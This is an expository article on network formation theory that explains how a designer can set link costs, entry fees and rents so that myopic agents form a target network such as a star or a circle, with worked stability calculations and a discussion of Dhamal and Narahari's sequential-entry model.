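# Designing incentives so that self-interested agents form a chosen network

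## What does it mean to design a network that its members build?

Network formation theory is a branch of game theory and economics that studies networks whose members choose their own links. The members may be people deciding which contacts to keep up, firms choosing research partners or countries signing trade agreements. Each link benefits the two members it connects but also takes their time, money or effort. Their many decisions about individual links together determine the shape of the network.

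An organiser may want a network to have one particular shape. Suppose the management of a company with twelve employees wants all news to pass through one person, who checks it before it goes further. This requires a star, in which one employee is in contact with the other eleven and there are no other contacts. Management cannot order two colleagues to keep up a contact that one of them finds a waste of time, or stop two others from talking over lunch, but it may be able to change the costs and benefits of contacts. Designing a network means setting costs, fees and payments so that employees who follow their own interests end up forming the star. The organiser is the designer, and the desired shape is the target network. Only the shape matters, so any of the twelve may end up at the centre.

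### The usual question and its inverse

In most of the theory, the payoffs are given and the question is which networks can last. Jackson and Wolinsky (1996) set this pattern in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*. They specified each member's payoff from every possible network, then worked out which networks the members would not change and which gave the largest total payoff.

In a 2012 conference paper, *Forming Networks of Strategic Agents with Desired Topologies*, Dhamal and Narahari started with a target network and asked which conditions on the payoffs would lead self-interested agents to form it. In the full treatment, *Formation of Stable Strategic Networks with Desired Topologies* (2015), they asked for conditions under which the target emerges "uniquely". Uniqueness matters because the same payoffs can make several different networks stable, so agents may not form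 a star even if it would last once formed.

*A Game Theoretic Perspective on Network Topologies* (2011) was an early step toward the inverse question. It constructed games whose players end up with a chosen degree distribution, meaning chosen numbers of members with one link, two links and so on. A degree distribution does not fully determine a network. Six members with two links each may form one ring or two separate triangles, and the method cannot specify which. Dhamal and Narahari acknowledged in *Sufficient Conditions for Formation of a Network Topology by Self-interested Agents* (2012) that other researchers had designed incentives with efficiency as the goal. Woodard and Parkes, for example, used mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs the rules of a game so that selfish play produces a wanted result. A company that wants its news checked has a different goal, since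 it may prefer the star even where another network would suit the employees better.

### Four target shapes

Mathematically, each member is a node, and a link joins two nodes. A node's degree is its number of links. The distance between two nodes is the number of links on the shortest path between them, or infinite if no path exists. Four shapes are common targets, and the table gives their size for twelve nodes.

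| Target network | Structure with 12 nodes | Links | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | One centre linked to 11 leaves | 11 | 2 |
| Complete network | Every pair linked | 66 | 1 |
| Balanced bipartite network | Two groups of six, with every link between the groups and none within them | 36 | 2 |
| 3-star | Three centres linked to each other, with three leaves each | 12 | 3 |

Dhamal and Narahari match each network shape to a use. The star suits information that somebody must verify before it spreads, such as a possible rumour, because anything one leaf sends to another passes through the centre. For the same reason, vaccinating the centre may be enough to keep a virus from spreading.

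The complete network suits urgent news that may arrive at any node and has to reach everybody even if some links fail. With twelve nodes, any two have a direct link and ten other routes that each pass through one other node. But it needs six times as many links as the star.

Balanced bipartite networks, also called bipartite Turán graphs, suit two sections of an organisation that need each other's knowledge. The designer links every member of one section to every member of the other to keep spare routes open, and leaves out links within each section to save time. The two sections must be equal in size or differ by one member.

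A k-star has k centres, all linked to each other, with the leaves spread over them as evenly as possible. Designers target it for very large networks when they want to control the flow of information without running everything through a single node. It needs at least 2k nodes, so that every centre has at least one leaf.

Dhamal and Narahari concede that it is generally difficult to determine which shape is desirable for a social network, and that one network may serve several purposes. The same people also belong to several networks at once. Friendship can make a business tie easier, and time spent on one network leaves less for another. Dhamal and Narahari set these interactions aside and treat each network as if it formed independently.

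### What a link is worth

To predict which links people will keep, a model has to put a value on them. The standard starting point is the connections model of Jackson and Wolinsky. A node benefits from every other node it can reach, directly or through others, but the benefit shrinks with distance. It pays only for its own direct links. In the symmetric version, where all nodes face the same benefits and costs, the utility of node i in network g is

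uᵢ(g) = Σ b(dᵢⱼ) − c · nᵢ

The sum runs over all other nodes j, dᵢⱼ is the distance from i to j, nᵢ is the degree of i, and c is the link cost, which the nodes at both ends each bear in full. The benefits b(1), b(2), b(3) are usually written b1, b2, b3, and an unreachable node gives no benefit. Jackson and Wolinsky used powers of a number δ between 0 and 1 as the benefits, and noted that their results carry over to any benefit that never rises with distance. The running example uses δ = 0.8, so b1 = 0.8, b2 = 0.64, b3 = 0.512 and b4 = 0.4096.

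In a three-node line, A–B–C, A and C each have one direct neighbour and one node at distance two, so each gets b1 + b2 − c = 1.44 − c. B has two direct neighbours and gets 2b1 − 2c = 1.6 − 2c. If c = 0.5, A and C get 0.94 each and B gets 0.60. B has c deducted for each of its two links and receives nothing for connecting A and C.

This line is also the smallest proper star, and the imbalance grows with the number of leaves. In the company's star of twelve, again with c = 0.5, the centre gets 11 × 0.3 = 3.3, while each leaf gets 0.3 + 10 × 0.64 = 6.7. A designer who wants a star must therefore make sure that someone is willing to be its centre.

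### When a network stays as it is

Jackson and Wolinsky's test for a lasting network is pairwise stability. A network g is pairwise stable if it meets two conditions:

- For every link ij in g, neither end gains by deleting it: uᵢ(g) ≥ uᵢ(g − ij) and uⱼ(g) ≥ uⱼ(g − ij).
- For every link ij missing from g, if adding it would make i better off, it would make j worse off: if uᵢ(g + ij) > uᵢ(g), then uⱼ(g + ij) < uⱼ(g).

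Here g − ij is the network without the link ij, and g + ij is the network with it. The second condition implies that a link forms when one side gains and the other is indifferent.

The two conditions treat adding and deleting links differently because a relationship such as a trading partnership or a friendship begins only if both sides agree, but either side can end it. Jackson (2001), in *The Stability and Efficiency of Economic and Social Networks*, contrasts such ties with advertising and links to websites, which need no consent and call for a different kind of model.

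The line A–B–C illustrates both conditions. With c = 0.5, A's utility would fall from 0.94 to 0 if it cut its link, and B's would fall from 0.60 to 0.30 if it cut one of its links. If A and C linked, each would have two direct links worth 0.3 apiece, and its utility would fall from 0.94 to 0.60. Nobody wants a change, so the line is pairwise stable. With c = 0.1, the same new link would raise A and C from 1.34 to 1.40, so they would add it and turn the line into a triangle. With c = 0.9, B would cut its link to C because doing so raises its utility from −0.2 to −0.1. C's utility would fall from 0.54 to 0, but C cannot prevent the cut.

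Nash equilibrium, the usual solution concept of game theory, is poorly suited to links that need mutual consent, because it requires only that no single player gain by changing their own choice. Jackson (2003), in *A Survey of Models of Network Formation*, shows this with a game of Roger Myerson's in which all players announce at once whom they want as partners, and a link forms where two players name each other. If nobody names anybody, no player can create a link by naming someone. The empty network is therefore always an equilibrium, however valuable the links would be. Pairwise stability avoids this problem by letting two nodes act together.

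Pairwise stability is still a weak test. It considers one link at a time and at most two nodes, so a network can pass even if some node would gain by dropping several links at once, or a larger group would gain by rearranging its links together. Jackson treats it as a necessary but possibly insufficient condition for a network to last.

To describe how agents might reach a pairwise stable network, Jackson and Watts defined the improving path in *The Evolution of Social and Economic Networks*. An improving path is a sequence of networks in which each differs from the previous one by a single link. A link can be deleted if at least one of the two nodes it connects gains, and added if at least one gains and the other does not lose. A network is pairwise stable exactly when no improving path leads out of it.

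An improving path may never end. In a four-person trading example that Jackson reproduces, two separate pairs, 1–2 and 3–4, give everyone a payoff of 7. Persons 2 and 3 then form a link, which raises their own payoffs to 8 and those of 1 and 4 to 13. Person 3 drops the link to 4, which raises 3's payoff to 11 and leaves 2 with 6. Person 2 drops the link to 3 to get back to 7. Persons 3 and 4, now both unlinked and earning nothing, link up again, and the cycle restarts. No network in this example is pairwise stable. A designer has to rule out such cycles as well as unwanted stable networks.

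Efficiency is a separate property. A network is efficient if no other network on the same nodes has a larger sum of utilities. This measure suits cases where members can compensate one another. Jackson also considers the weaker Pareto criterion, which a network meets if no other network makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The line with c = 0.9 is efficient, with a total of 0.88 against 0 for the empty network, but B cuts its links.

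The designer's interest can differ from both. Jackson and Wolinsky analyze a firm with three workers in which each worker's wage is half the surplus from employing that worker. With δ = 0.8 and c = 0.2, their formulas give the line a total value of 3.68 and the triangle 3.60, so the line is efficient. But in the line, all output stops if the middle worker quits, so that worker bargains for a wage of 1.12. In the triangle, nobody is indispensable and each worker gets 0.80. The owner earns a profit of 1.12 with the line and 1.20 with the triangle, and so prefers the less efficient network.

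### What the designer can change

The most direct way to shape the network is to change the cost of maintaining a link. In Dhamal and Narahari's workplace example, more individual work makes it harder for employees to keep up contacts, while more collaborative work raises the benefit of having them. A designer who controls admission can also charge an entry fee that depends on whom the newcomer joins through, and can fix the order of arrival, for instance by letting people in one at a time. Some target networks need help at the start, so the designer may pay a few initial members to form a chosen core, the base graph, from which the rest of the network grows.

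The designer's remaining tool is transfers. The rule that determines what each member gets from a network may arise from bargaining or from the benefits themselves, but Jackson notes that it can also be "an object of economic design", altered through taxes, subsidies or payments between members. *Network Interventions* (2026) models a planner who subsidises both what agents do and the links they form. The planner subsidises each link as a whole, because they may see how strong it is without seeing which agent maintains it. This model uses the same tool as the inverse problem, but its planner wants more activity rather than a particular network.

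The answers to the inverse question are mostly ranges, such as a c between b1 − b2 and b1, which is between 0.16 and 0.8 in the running example. Knowing the range doesn't settle whether a company can move the cost of a contact into it. Dhamal's thesis, *New Models and Methods for Formation and Analysis of Social Networks* (2017), leaves the design of incentives for meeting the conditions to future work. The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so the target is certain to form inside the range but may form under other settings too.

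The certainty depends on the agents being simple. All nodes have the same benefits and link cost, and differ only in their position. They know the whole network and can propose links to distant nodes. They are also myopic. When a node gets a chance to act, it makes the single change that most increases its immediate utility, without considering how others will respond. If no change would increase its utility, it does nothing. These assumptions hold throughout, except in models that explicitly relax one.

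Myopia is the most debatable of them. Jackson finds it natural in large networks such as the internet, where a firm connecting its computers does not try to forecast how its decision will affect the network's later growth. But airlines choosing alliance partners may think hard about how their rivals will react.

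## Why is it not enough that the target network is stable?

When the same payoffs make several networks stable, the outcome depends on where the agents start and who meets whom.

### Stable networks at each link cost

Jackson and Wolinsky worked out which networks are pairwise stable in the symmetric connections model. The answer depends on how the link cost c compares with b1, the benefit from a direct neighbour, and with b1 − b2, the extra benefit of having a node one step away rather than two.

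| Link cost c | In the running example | Pairwise stable networks |
|---|---|---|
| Below b1 − b2 | Below 0.16 | The complete network and no other |
| Between b1 − b2 and b1 | 0.16 to 0.8 | The star, but often others too |
| Above b1 | Above 0.8 | The empty network; in any other, every linked node has at least two links |

When the link cost c is less than b1 − b2, any two unlinked nodes gain by linking. They are at least two steps apart, so each gets at most b2 from the other. A link raises this to b1 and cannot lengthen any other distance, so each node gains at least b1 − b2 − c, which is positive. No node gains by cutting a link, because that saves c and loses at least b1 − b2. The agents therefore keep adding links until the network is complete, whatever network they start from. A designer who wants the complete network only needs to bring c below 0.16.

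In the middle range, the star is stable because no node gains by adding or cutting a link. A link between two leaves would bring each of them b1 − b2, which is less than its cost c. The centre would lose b1 − c by dropping a leaf, and a leaf that cut its only link would lose its entire payoff. With three nodes, the star is also the only stable network. If a node has no links, it and another node both gain by linking, since c is below b1. In a triangle, each node gains by cutting a link, because it saves c and loses only b1 − b2.

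When the link cost c exceeds the direct benefit b1, no player keeps a link to a node that brings no further contacts. The leaves of a star bring none, so the centre drops its links to them and the star is not stable. The only stable network can then be useless to the designer. Jackson shows that with four players and c between 0.8 and 1.12, the only stable network is the empty one.

At every link cost, a stable network has at most one connected group, and any remaining nodes have no links. Suppose there were two groups, with i keeping a link to j in one. A node k in the other group would gain more than i does from a link to j, because k would also reach i. By the same reasoning, j would gain from linking to k, so the two groups would join. A designer therefore cannot obtain two separate stars in this model.

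### Four players at a link cost of 0.2

With four players, the star is no longer the only stable network. At c = 0.2 in the running example, each leaf of the star gets b1 + 2b2 − c = 1.88 and the centre gets 3b1 − 3c = 1.80. A circle is also stable. Each node in it has two neighbours and one node at distance two, so everyone gets 2b1 + b2 − 2c = 1.84. The table lists every possible change of one link.

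| Network | Change | Utility of those who decide |
|---|---|---|
| Star | A leaf cuts its link | Falls from 1.88 to 0 |
| Star | The centre cuts a link | Falls from 1.80 to 1.20 |
| Star | Two leaves link | Falls from 1.88 to 1.84 for both |
| Circle | A node cuts a link | Falls from 1.84 to 1.75 |
| Circle | Two opposite nodes link | Falls from 1.84 to 1.80 for both |

Every change makes the nodes that would have to decide on it worse off, so both networks are pairwise stable.

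Four nodes can form eleven different shapes, and the other nine do not last at this cost. In five of them, some nodes cannot reach each other, and two such nodes gain by linking. Three others contain a triangle, and a node in a triangle gains 0.04 by cutting one of its links in that triangle. The last is the line A–B–C–D, whose ends are three steps apart. A link between the ends is worth b1 − b3 = 0.288 to each and costs 0.2, so they add it and the line becomes a circle.

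If c is above 0.288, the two ends of the line no longer want to link to each other. The line is then stable and the circle is not, because each node in the circle would rather cut a link and accept a longer path to that neighbor. So for any c between 0.16 and 0.8, some network other than the star is also stable.

These rivals are small versions of other target networks. The circle of four is the balanced bipartite network with two nodes on each side, and the line of four is the 2-star with one leaf per centre. Larger groups can also have more than one stable network. In the company of twelve, with c = 0.2, both the star and the balanced bipartite network with six employees on each side are stable. In the bipartite network, an employee who cuts a link ends up three steps from the other person instead of one, which loses 0.288 and saves 0.2. Adding a link to someone on the same side would bring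 0.16 and cost 0.2.

### When everyone is present from the start

*A Dynamic Model of Network Formation* (Watts, 2001) studies which stable network players reach if they meet at random. All players are present from the start, with no links. In each period, a pair chosen uniformly at random adds or cuts its link if that would be a step on an improving path. For c between b1 − b2 and b1, Watts proved that the probability of ending in a star goes to zero as the number of players grows. In Jackson's summary, the order of meetings that a star requires becomes increasingly rare relative to the orders that lead elsewhere.

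The payoffs explain why the order matters. The first two players to meet form a link, since c is below b1. The next player has to meet one of these two, who becomes the centre. After that, every player without links must meet the centre before meeting anyone else. If such a player, D, meets a leaf first, they form a link because both gain from it. D is then two steps from the centre and would still like a direct link, but the centre refuses because it would gain only b1 − b2, which is less than c. If two players without links meet each other first, they form a pair. One of them may later link to the centre, but the centre then has no reason to accept the other.

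It is possible to calculate the exact odds. Suppose a partial star has k nodes, with k at least 3, and the other n − k players still have no links. The next link to form is equally likely to be any that a meeting would produce:

- n − k possible links join the centre to a new player;
- (k − 1)(n − k) join a leaf to a new player;
- (n − k)(n − k − 1)/2 join two new players.

Only a link to the centre keeps the star possible, so the chance of getting through this step is 2/(n + k − 1). When k is 2, either player can still become the centre, and the chance is 4/(n + 1). Multiplying over all steps gives

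P(star) = 2ⁿ⁻¹ · n! / (2n − 2)!

For three players, this probability is 1. For four it is 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15, or 27%, and at c = 0.2 the other 73% of runs end in the circle. It falls to 1/21, just under 5%, for five players, about 0.6% for six, and less than one in a billion for the company of twelve.

The link cost c does not appear in the formula, so the odds are the same for any c between 0.16 and 0.8, and a designer who has brought c into this range cannot improve them by adjusting it within the range. Song and van der Schaar (2015) make a related point in *Dynamic Network Formation with Foresighted Agents*, which is that under random meetings, the pairs chosen early determine whether the efficient network forms. In this cost range, the efficient network is the star. The designer can change the order in which people arrive and the cost of joining, and an entry fee can determine whether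 the star or the circle forms.

### Three meanings of a unique outcome

A designer who hopes for a unique outcome could mean any of three things:

- the target is the only stable network;
- the target is the only network that a given process reaches from a given start;
- the target is the network the agents return to in the long run, even if they sometimes make mistakes.

The complete network meets all three descriptions when c is below 0.16. In other cases they come apart.

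Agents may never reach a network even if it is the only stable one. *A Characterization of Stochastically Stable Networks* (Tercieux and Vannetelbosch, 2004) gives an example with five players in which only the complete network is stable, and everyone in it gets a payoff of 8. In networks with three to nine links, each linked player gets 9 minus the number of links, so linked players get less as links are added, until the tenth link completes the network. Players who start without links never get near the complete network. Players 1, 2 and 3 keep cycling through networks with one or two links among themselves, because one of them always gains by changing partners.

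Conversely, a network can be the only outcome of a process even though other networks are stable. At c = 0.2, four players who start from the line A–B–C–D always end in the circle, because adding a link between A and D is the only change that gets the required consent. A would also benefit from a link to C, and D from a link to B, but C and B would refuse because each would gain only 0.16 from a link that costs them 0.2. The star is also stable, but no improving path leads to it from the line.

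The empty network is an important starting point because agents can get stuck there. Jackson and Wolinsky describe a stable network of sixteen players shaped like a tetrahedron, with one player at each corner and two more along each edge. With δ = 0.9 and c = 1, its total value is about 140 by their formula. But two players with no other contacts would each lose 0.1 by linking, so no one forms the first link from the empty network.

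Dhamal and Narahari study this kind of uniqueness. They specify a process and a starting network, then give conditions under which every run ends in the target network. A designer who can control both does not need to make every other network unstable, but the guarantee may fail if the agents start from a different network.

### Mistakes and the long run

The third meaning of stability does not depend on the starting network. *The Evolution of Social and Economic Networks* adds a small probability of error, ε, to the process of random meetings. When chance picks a pair of agents, they do what they want with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε the opposite happens, so a link they both wanted to keep disappears or a link they did not want appears. The process now never stops and can get from any network to any other. A network is stochastically stable if the share of time the process spends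 in it does not vanish as ε approaches zero.

Stochastic stability depends on how many mistakes it takes to leave each network. For the four players at c = 0.2, one mistake is enough to move from a star to a circle or from a circle to a star. If a star loses a link by mistake, the player left alone may meet a leaf before meeting the centre, which produces a line and then a circle. If a circle gains a diagonal by mistake, the players may cut two of the outer links rather than the diagonal, which leaves a star. Both shapes are therefore stochastically stable.

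In the long run, the circle is much more common than the star. Counting the possible next steps shows that a mistake in a star leads to a circle with probability 2/3. A mistake in a circle leads to a star with probability only 4/45, because most mistakes there delete a link, and the two players at the ends of the resulting line restore it. Moves in the two directions must balance in the long run, so as ε approaches zero, the players spend 2/17 of their time in a star, about 12%, and 15/17 in a circle. A designer who wants the star would do worse by waiting for the long run than by relying on the first network to settle, which is a star with probability 27%.

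In other cases mistakes do select a single network, but it may be worse for everybody than another stable network. In another example from Tercieux and Vannetelbosch, four players get 10 each if there are no links. Otherwise every linked player gets the number of links in the network, and an unlinked player gets nothing. The empty network and the complete network, which gives each player 6, are both stable. One accidental link is enough to leave the empty network. The two linked players would like to undo it, but if chance picks another pair first, that pair links as well, and from two links onward everybody gains by adding more. To get back, the players would have to lose five of the six links by accident. With ε = 0.01, the probability of an error at a single meeting is one in a hundred, and the probability of errors at five meetings in a row is one in ten billion. As ε shrinks, the players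 spend almost all their time in the complete network.

Finding the stochastically stable networks usually requires comparing many such routes, and the known methods become exponentially slower as networks grow. Tercieux and Vannetelbosch give a condition that avoids this comparison. If agents always return to a network after any change to at most half of all possible links, that network is the only stochastically stable one. This would be a strong assurance for a designer, but often no network meets the condition. At c = 0.2, neither the star nor the circle does, since a single mistake can turn each into the other.

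### When no network is stable

Sometimes the agents never settle on a network. In Jackson and Watts's trading example, four people keep cycling through the same four networks. This happens because only the two people joined by a link bear its cost, while others also benefit from the trade that passes through it. Person 3 drops the link to person 4 because it costs person 3 more than person 3 gains from it, regardless of how much person 4 loses.

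Jackson and Watts found a condition that excludes such cycles. Suppose every network can be given a number w such that, for any two networks g and g′ that differ by one link, the agents move from g to g′ exactly when w(g′) is larger than w(g). The function w resembles what game theorists call a potential function. Each change raises w, so the agents can never return to a network they have left, and since there are only finitely many networks, they must eventually stop at a stable one. The trading example has no such function, because w would have to rise four times in a row and end at its starting value. The converse also holds if, for every two networks one link apart, the agents want to move in one direction or the other. In that case, a suitable w exists whenever there are no cycles.

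The connections model with four players and c = 0.2 passes this test. One ranking that works puts the complete network at the bottom and the star and circle at the top. The process can end at either the star or the circle, so ruling out cycles still leaves the designer with two possible outcomes.

Jackson notes that a simple way to get a potential function is to divide the network's total value equally among all players and use each player's share as w. In the trading example, the line that links all four people is worth 42, or 10.5 per person. If person 3 drops the link to person 4, the remaining line of three is worth 28, or 7 for each of the four people, so person 3 would keep the link.

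A potential function can also help predict the long run. *The Strength of Local Structures in Decentralized Network Formation* (2025) models agents who meet at random and value the structures their links form. If all players in a structure give it the same value, the game has a potential, and we can compute explicitly how often each network occurs. The connections model does not fit this case because the middle node of a line gets nothing for connecting the other two.

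Allowing links of different strengths can also ensure that a stable network exists. *Stability and Perfection in Constrained Weighted Network Games* (2026) credits Bich and Morhaim with showing that this holds under broad conditions. Payoffs have to change continuously with the strength of the links, and as any one link gets stronger, a player's payoff must not fall and then rise again. But the stable network may not be unique, since Bich and Fixary found that for broad classes of these games the number of stable networks is generically odd, which could mean three or five rather than one.

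To find out how common these problems are, Herings, Predtetchinski and Seel (2026), in *The Expected Number of Pairwise Stable Networks*, drew every player's payoff from every network at random. With three players there are eight possible networks, and on average 1.25 of them are stable. The empty network is stable with probability 50/108 and the complete network with probability only 4/108, because either player on a link can cut it. As the number of players grows, the share of networks that are stable approaches zero, but the number of stable networks goes to infinity. For twelve players, their growth formula gives tens of billions of stable networks. Payoffs in a real organisation are much more regular than random draws, so these numbers do not carry over directly. They suggest, though, that in large groups without special structure, a designer is far more likely to face too many stable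 networks than none.

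## How do one-by-one entry and an entry fee steer the outcome?

When four players are all present from the start and a link costs 0.2, random meetings produce the star in 27% of runs and the circle in the rest. In Dhamal and Narahari's model, players instead join one at a time, and each newcomer pays a fee that depends on which player it contacts first. This lets the designer guarantee either network at the same link cost.

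### Joining one at a time

The network starts as a single node. Every later node enters in the same way:

1. The newcomer proposes a link to one node in the network, or stays out.
2. The contacted node accepts unless the link would lower its own utility.
3. Once the newcomer is in, nodes take turns in random order. On its turn, a node makes its best single change, if it has one, and proposes only links that the other node would accept.
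4. When no node wants to change anything, the network is pairwise stable and the next newcomer may arrive.

Like Watts's process, this one consists of myopic one-link changes. Watts's process picks a pair at random, and the pair considers only the link between them, whereas this one picks a single random node, which compares all its possible links. A bigger difference is that members here cannot recruit people who have not joined yet, and two outsiders cannot form a separate pair that would spoil the star.

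If a newcomer stays out, the network stops growing, but growth can resume if costs or benefits change. The entry process can be combined with other payoff functions or another test of stability.

### The full utility function

Dhamal and Narahari keep the direct benefits, link costs and indirect benefits of the connections model and add three terms:

- An entry fee of c0 for every link that the contacted node already has. The newcomer pays it once, when it makes its first link.
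- Rents paid to essential nodes. A node is essential for two others if it lies on every path between them, so that they cannot reach each other without it. When a pair depends on at least one essential node, each of the two gives up a fraction γ of its benefit from the other.
- Rents received for being essential. If several nodes are essential for the same pair, they share the pair's payment equally.

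For a node i that enters through node t, the sum is

uᵢ = −c0 · nₜ + nᵢ(b1 − c) + Σ b(dᵢⱼ) − γ Σ b(dᵢⱼ) + Σ 2γ · b(d(y,z)) / e(y,z)

The fee term applies only while i is entering, and nₜ is the number of links t has before i joins. The first sum runs over all nodes at distance two or more. The second runs over only those that i cannot reach without passing through an essential node. The last runs over all pairs y, z for which i is essential, and e(y,z) is the number of essential nodes between them.

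The table works this out for a star of four nodes with c = 0.2 and γ = 0.1.

| Term | Centre | Leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Direct benefits | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Link costs | −3 × 0.2 = −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Indirect benefits | 0 | 2 × 0.64 = 1.28 |
| Rents paid | 0 | −2 × 0.064 = −0.128 |
| Rents received | 3 × 0.128 = 0.384 | 0 |
| Utility after entry | 2.184 | 1.752 |
| Entry fee, paid once | 0 | 2c0 for the last leaf to join |

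The centre connects three pairs of leaves and collects a rent of 0.064 from each leaf in a pair, or 0.128 per pair. Without rents, the centre would get 1.80 and each leaf 1.88. Rents turn the centre from the worst position in the star into the best, while the total stays at 7.44 because they only move utility between nodes.

But rents also give the leaves a reason to bypass the centre. Two leaves that link no longer pay to reach each other, and each ends up with 1.776 instead of 1.752. So at a link cost of 0.2, the star is stable without rents but unstable with γ = 0.1. A designer who rewards the centre this way has to keep link costs a little higher, at 0.224 or more in this example.

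Nobody pays rent in a circle, because two paths connect every pair of nodes and so no node is essential. Dhamal and Narahari concede that this is a simplification. A node on the shortest of several paths has some bargaining power, since a detour would lower the benefit, but in their model it receives nothing. They took the idea of essential nodes from Goyal and Vega-Redondo but divide the benefits differently. They justify a fixed γ by arguing that the pair produces the benefit and will not give up more than a certain share of it, and that the essential nodes know this and charge exactly that share.

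### Ruling out every other outcome

Dhamal and Narahari want to guarantee that the network has the target shape every time it settles, whatever its size and whoever moves first. They use mathematical induction, first finding conditions under which two nodes form the shape. They then assume that n − 1 nodes have formed it and look for conditions under which the next arrival extends it to n nodes.

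For the star, they draw the possible moves as a game tree, in which each branch is one change that some node could make. The tree starts with a newcomer facing a finished star. For the newcomer to join the centre, as intended, the newcomer must gain and the centre must not lose. To keep the newcomer from joining a leaf instead, either the newcomer must prefer the centre or the leaf must refuse. Once the newcomer has joined the centre, the star could still be destroyed if the centre cut a link, a leaf cut its link, or two leaves linked to each other. Each of these changes must leave the node that decides on it no better off.

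Each requirement is an inequality in the benefits, c, c0 and γ. If the values satisfy all of them, no run can leave the intended path. Because the agents look only one step ahead, the analysis can read the tree from the root down. With farsighted agents, it would have to start from the final outcomes and work backwards.

Some of the possible inequalities contradict each other. A leaf would refuse a newcomer only if the link cost exceeded b1, but at that cost the second node would never have joined the first. To get a star, the designer therefore has to rely on the newcomer preferring to link to the centre.

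The method also yields conditions that are sufficient but not necessary. Under some settings, a newcomer that connects to a leaf might still end up in a star after a few more changes. Dhamal and Narahari rule out that connection anyway, because following the later changes would make the proof longer.

Symmetry keeps the number of cases small. In a star of twelve nodes, agents could cut any of 11 links or link any of 55 pairs of leaves, but the three cases above cover all of these because every leaf is in the same position. Formally, two nodes are of the same type if some relabelling of the nodes puts one in the other's place and keeps the set of links the same. Two possible links of a node are of the same type if such a relabelling swaps their far ends and leaves the node itself in place.

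In a 2-star with two leaves per centre, all four leaves are the same type of node, but the possible links between them are of two types. A leaf would gain 0.16 before costs from a link to the leaf that shares its centre, and 0.288 from a link to a leaf of the other centre. Each type of link therefore needs its own inequality.

*Optimal Network Design under Node Failures* (2026) uses the same shortcut for networks split into several groups, where each node is linked to every node outside its own group and to none inside it. The designer only needs to check one new link inside each group and one deletion for each ordered pair of groups. With twelve nodes in groups of three, four and five, nine checks replace a search through 47 existing and 19 missing links. Less regular networks have more types and therefore more inequalities. For these, *New Models and Methods for Formation and Analysis of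 Social Networks* suggests settling for conditions that produce the target network with high probability.

### Star or circle

To see what the fee does, take γ = 0 and c = 0.2. The second node contacts the first and pays no fee, because the first has no links yet. The third pays a fee of c0 to contact either of them, and the result is a line, A–B–C. The line is stable at this link cost, and the fourth node, D, then arrives.

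If D joins the middle node B, it gets one direct neighbour and two nodes at distance two, and it pays for B's two links:

b1 − c + 2b2 − 2c0 = 1.88 − 2c0

If D joins an end, say A, it gets one node at each of the distances one, two and three, and it pays for A's one link:

b1 − c + b2 + b3 − c0 = 1.752 − c0

If D joins the middle instead of an end, it gains an extra b2 − b3 = 0.128 in benefits but pays an extra c0 in fees. D therefore joins the middle if c0 is below 0.128 and an end if c0 is above it.

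| Entry factor c0 | D joins the middle | D joins an end | Final network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.88 | 1.752 | Star |
| 0.1 | 1.68 | 1.652 | Star |
| 0.2 | 1.48 | 1.552 | Circle |

With c0 = 0.2, D joins A and the network becomes the line D–A–B–C, which always closes into a circle at this link cost. Any node D contacts will agree to the link, because a newcomer brings it a benefit of 0.8 for a cost of 0.2. D alone chooses where to enter, so a fee on the newcomer can determine the final shape.

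As the top row of the table shows, one-by-one entry produces the star even without a fee, because each newcomer links directly to the best-connected node. For the company of twelve, controlling the order of arrival raises the chance of a star from less than one in a billion to certainty. A designer who wants a star only needs to keep the fee low, while one who wants a different network can use the fee to steer the outcome.

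The threshold of 0.128 does not change as the star grows. The twelfth employee to arrive finds a centre with ten links and gets 7.0 − 10c0 by joining it, or 5.848 − c0 by joining a leaf. Joining the centre brings 9 × 0.128 more in benefits and costs 9c0 more in fees, so it is still the better choice when c0 is below 0.128. The designer can therefore set c0 once, without knowing how many people will eventually join.

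The designer can charge only up to a limit. The third node gets 1.24 before the fee, so with c0 above 1.24 it stays out and the network never grows beyond two nodes. A flat fee would not steer where nodes join, because if D had to pay 0.5 to join anywhere, both of its options would be worth 0.5 less and it would still choose the middle.

The calculation assumes that D is myopic. If D foresaw the line closing into a circle, it would expect 1.84 − c0 from joining an end, and would prefer that to joining the middle for any c0 above 0.04. At c0 = 0.1, myopic newcomers build the star, but if D alone were farsighted, a circle would form instead. A designer who wants the star but doesn't know how far ahead agents look should set a very low fee or none.

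### Why a fee on the first link is enough

At c0 = 0.2, D finds it too expensive to enter through B, the middle node, and it cannot avoid the fee by joining A first and then linking to B for free. D would gain 0.088 from the second link, but B refuses it because B already reaches D through A.

B would have accepted a link with D when D was a newcomer, because the link would have let B reach someone it otherwise couldn't. Now that D is a member, B rejects the link because it would only shorten an existing path. A newcomer can therefore choose its partners freely only once, when it enters, and a fee charged at that moment is enough to influence where it ends up.

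Charging the same fee for later links would even prevent the circle, leaving the network a line. The last link, between D and C, is worth 0.088 to each of them after link costs. Each has one link at that point, so whoever proposed the new one would owe a fee of c0. But c0 must exceed 0.128 to make D join at an end of the line, so the fee would be more than the link is worth.

### Who can make newcomers wait?

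Dhamal and Narahari admit that it may seem unnatural for newcomers to wait until a network has settled, but they justify the assumption for networks in which an administrator controls entry. A company that hires one person at a time comes close to this, unlike a group of friends.

Waiting between entries matters more for some target networks than for others. Once a newcomer has joined the centre of a star, no node wants to change its links, so the next newcomer can enter immediately. The balanced bipartite network takes longer to settle. Suppose c0 = 0.3, a value that also leads four nodes to form a circle. If a fifth node, E, waits for the circle to close, it links to one of the four and then to the node opposite that one. This puts two nodes on one side of the network and three on the other, as the designer intended.

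If E arrives one step too early, while the network is still the line D–A–B–C, the designer can end up with the wrong network. E gets 1.79 by joining an inner node and 1.86 by joining an end, so it joins an end. The two ends of the resulting line of five may then link and form a ring. The ring is also stable, because a node would lose 0.32 on balance by cutting a link, and a new link would bring it 0.16 but cost 0.2.

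The administrator must also make sure newcomers have no links to each other before they enter. Two new employees who already know each other break this rule, even if they start a month apart.

Newcomers must also know the network well enough to compare every possible contact. *The formation of networks with local spillovers and limited observability* (2016) presents another model of sequential entry, in which newcomers see only a sample of the existing agents and those agents' neighbours. That could be enough for a star, because a newcomer who meets a single leaf also sees the centre and can join it if the rules allow a link to anyone it has seen.

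The same article cites patent studies that found hardly any knowledge flows between people more than two steps apart. If b3 is close to zero, joining a leaf is much less attractive. With b2 still at 0.64, the threshold for c0 then rises from 0.128 to about 0.64. A designer could charge far more and still get a star, but would need a much higher fee to get the circle.

### Is the fee a price or an effort?

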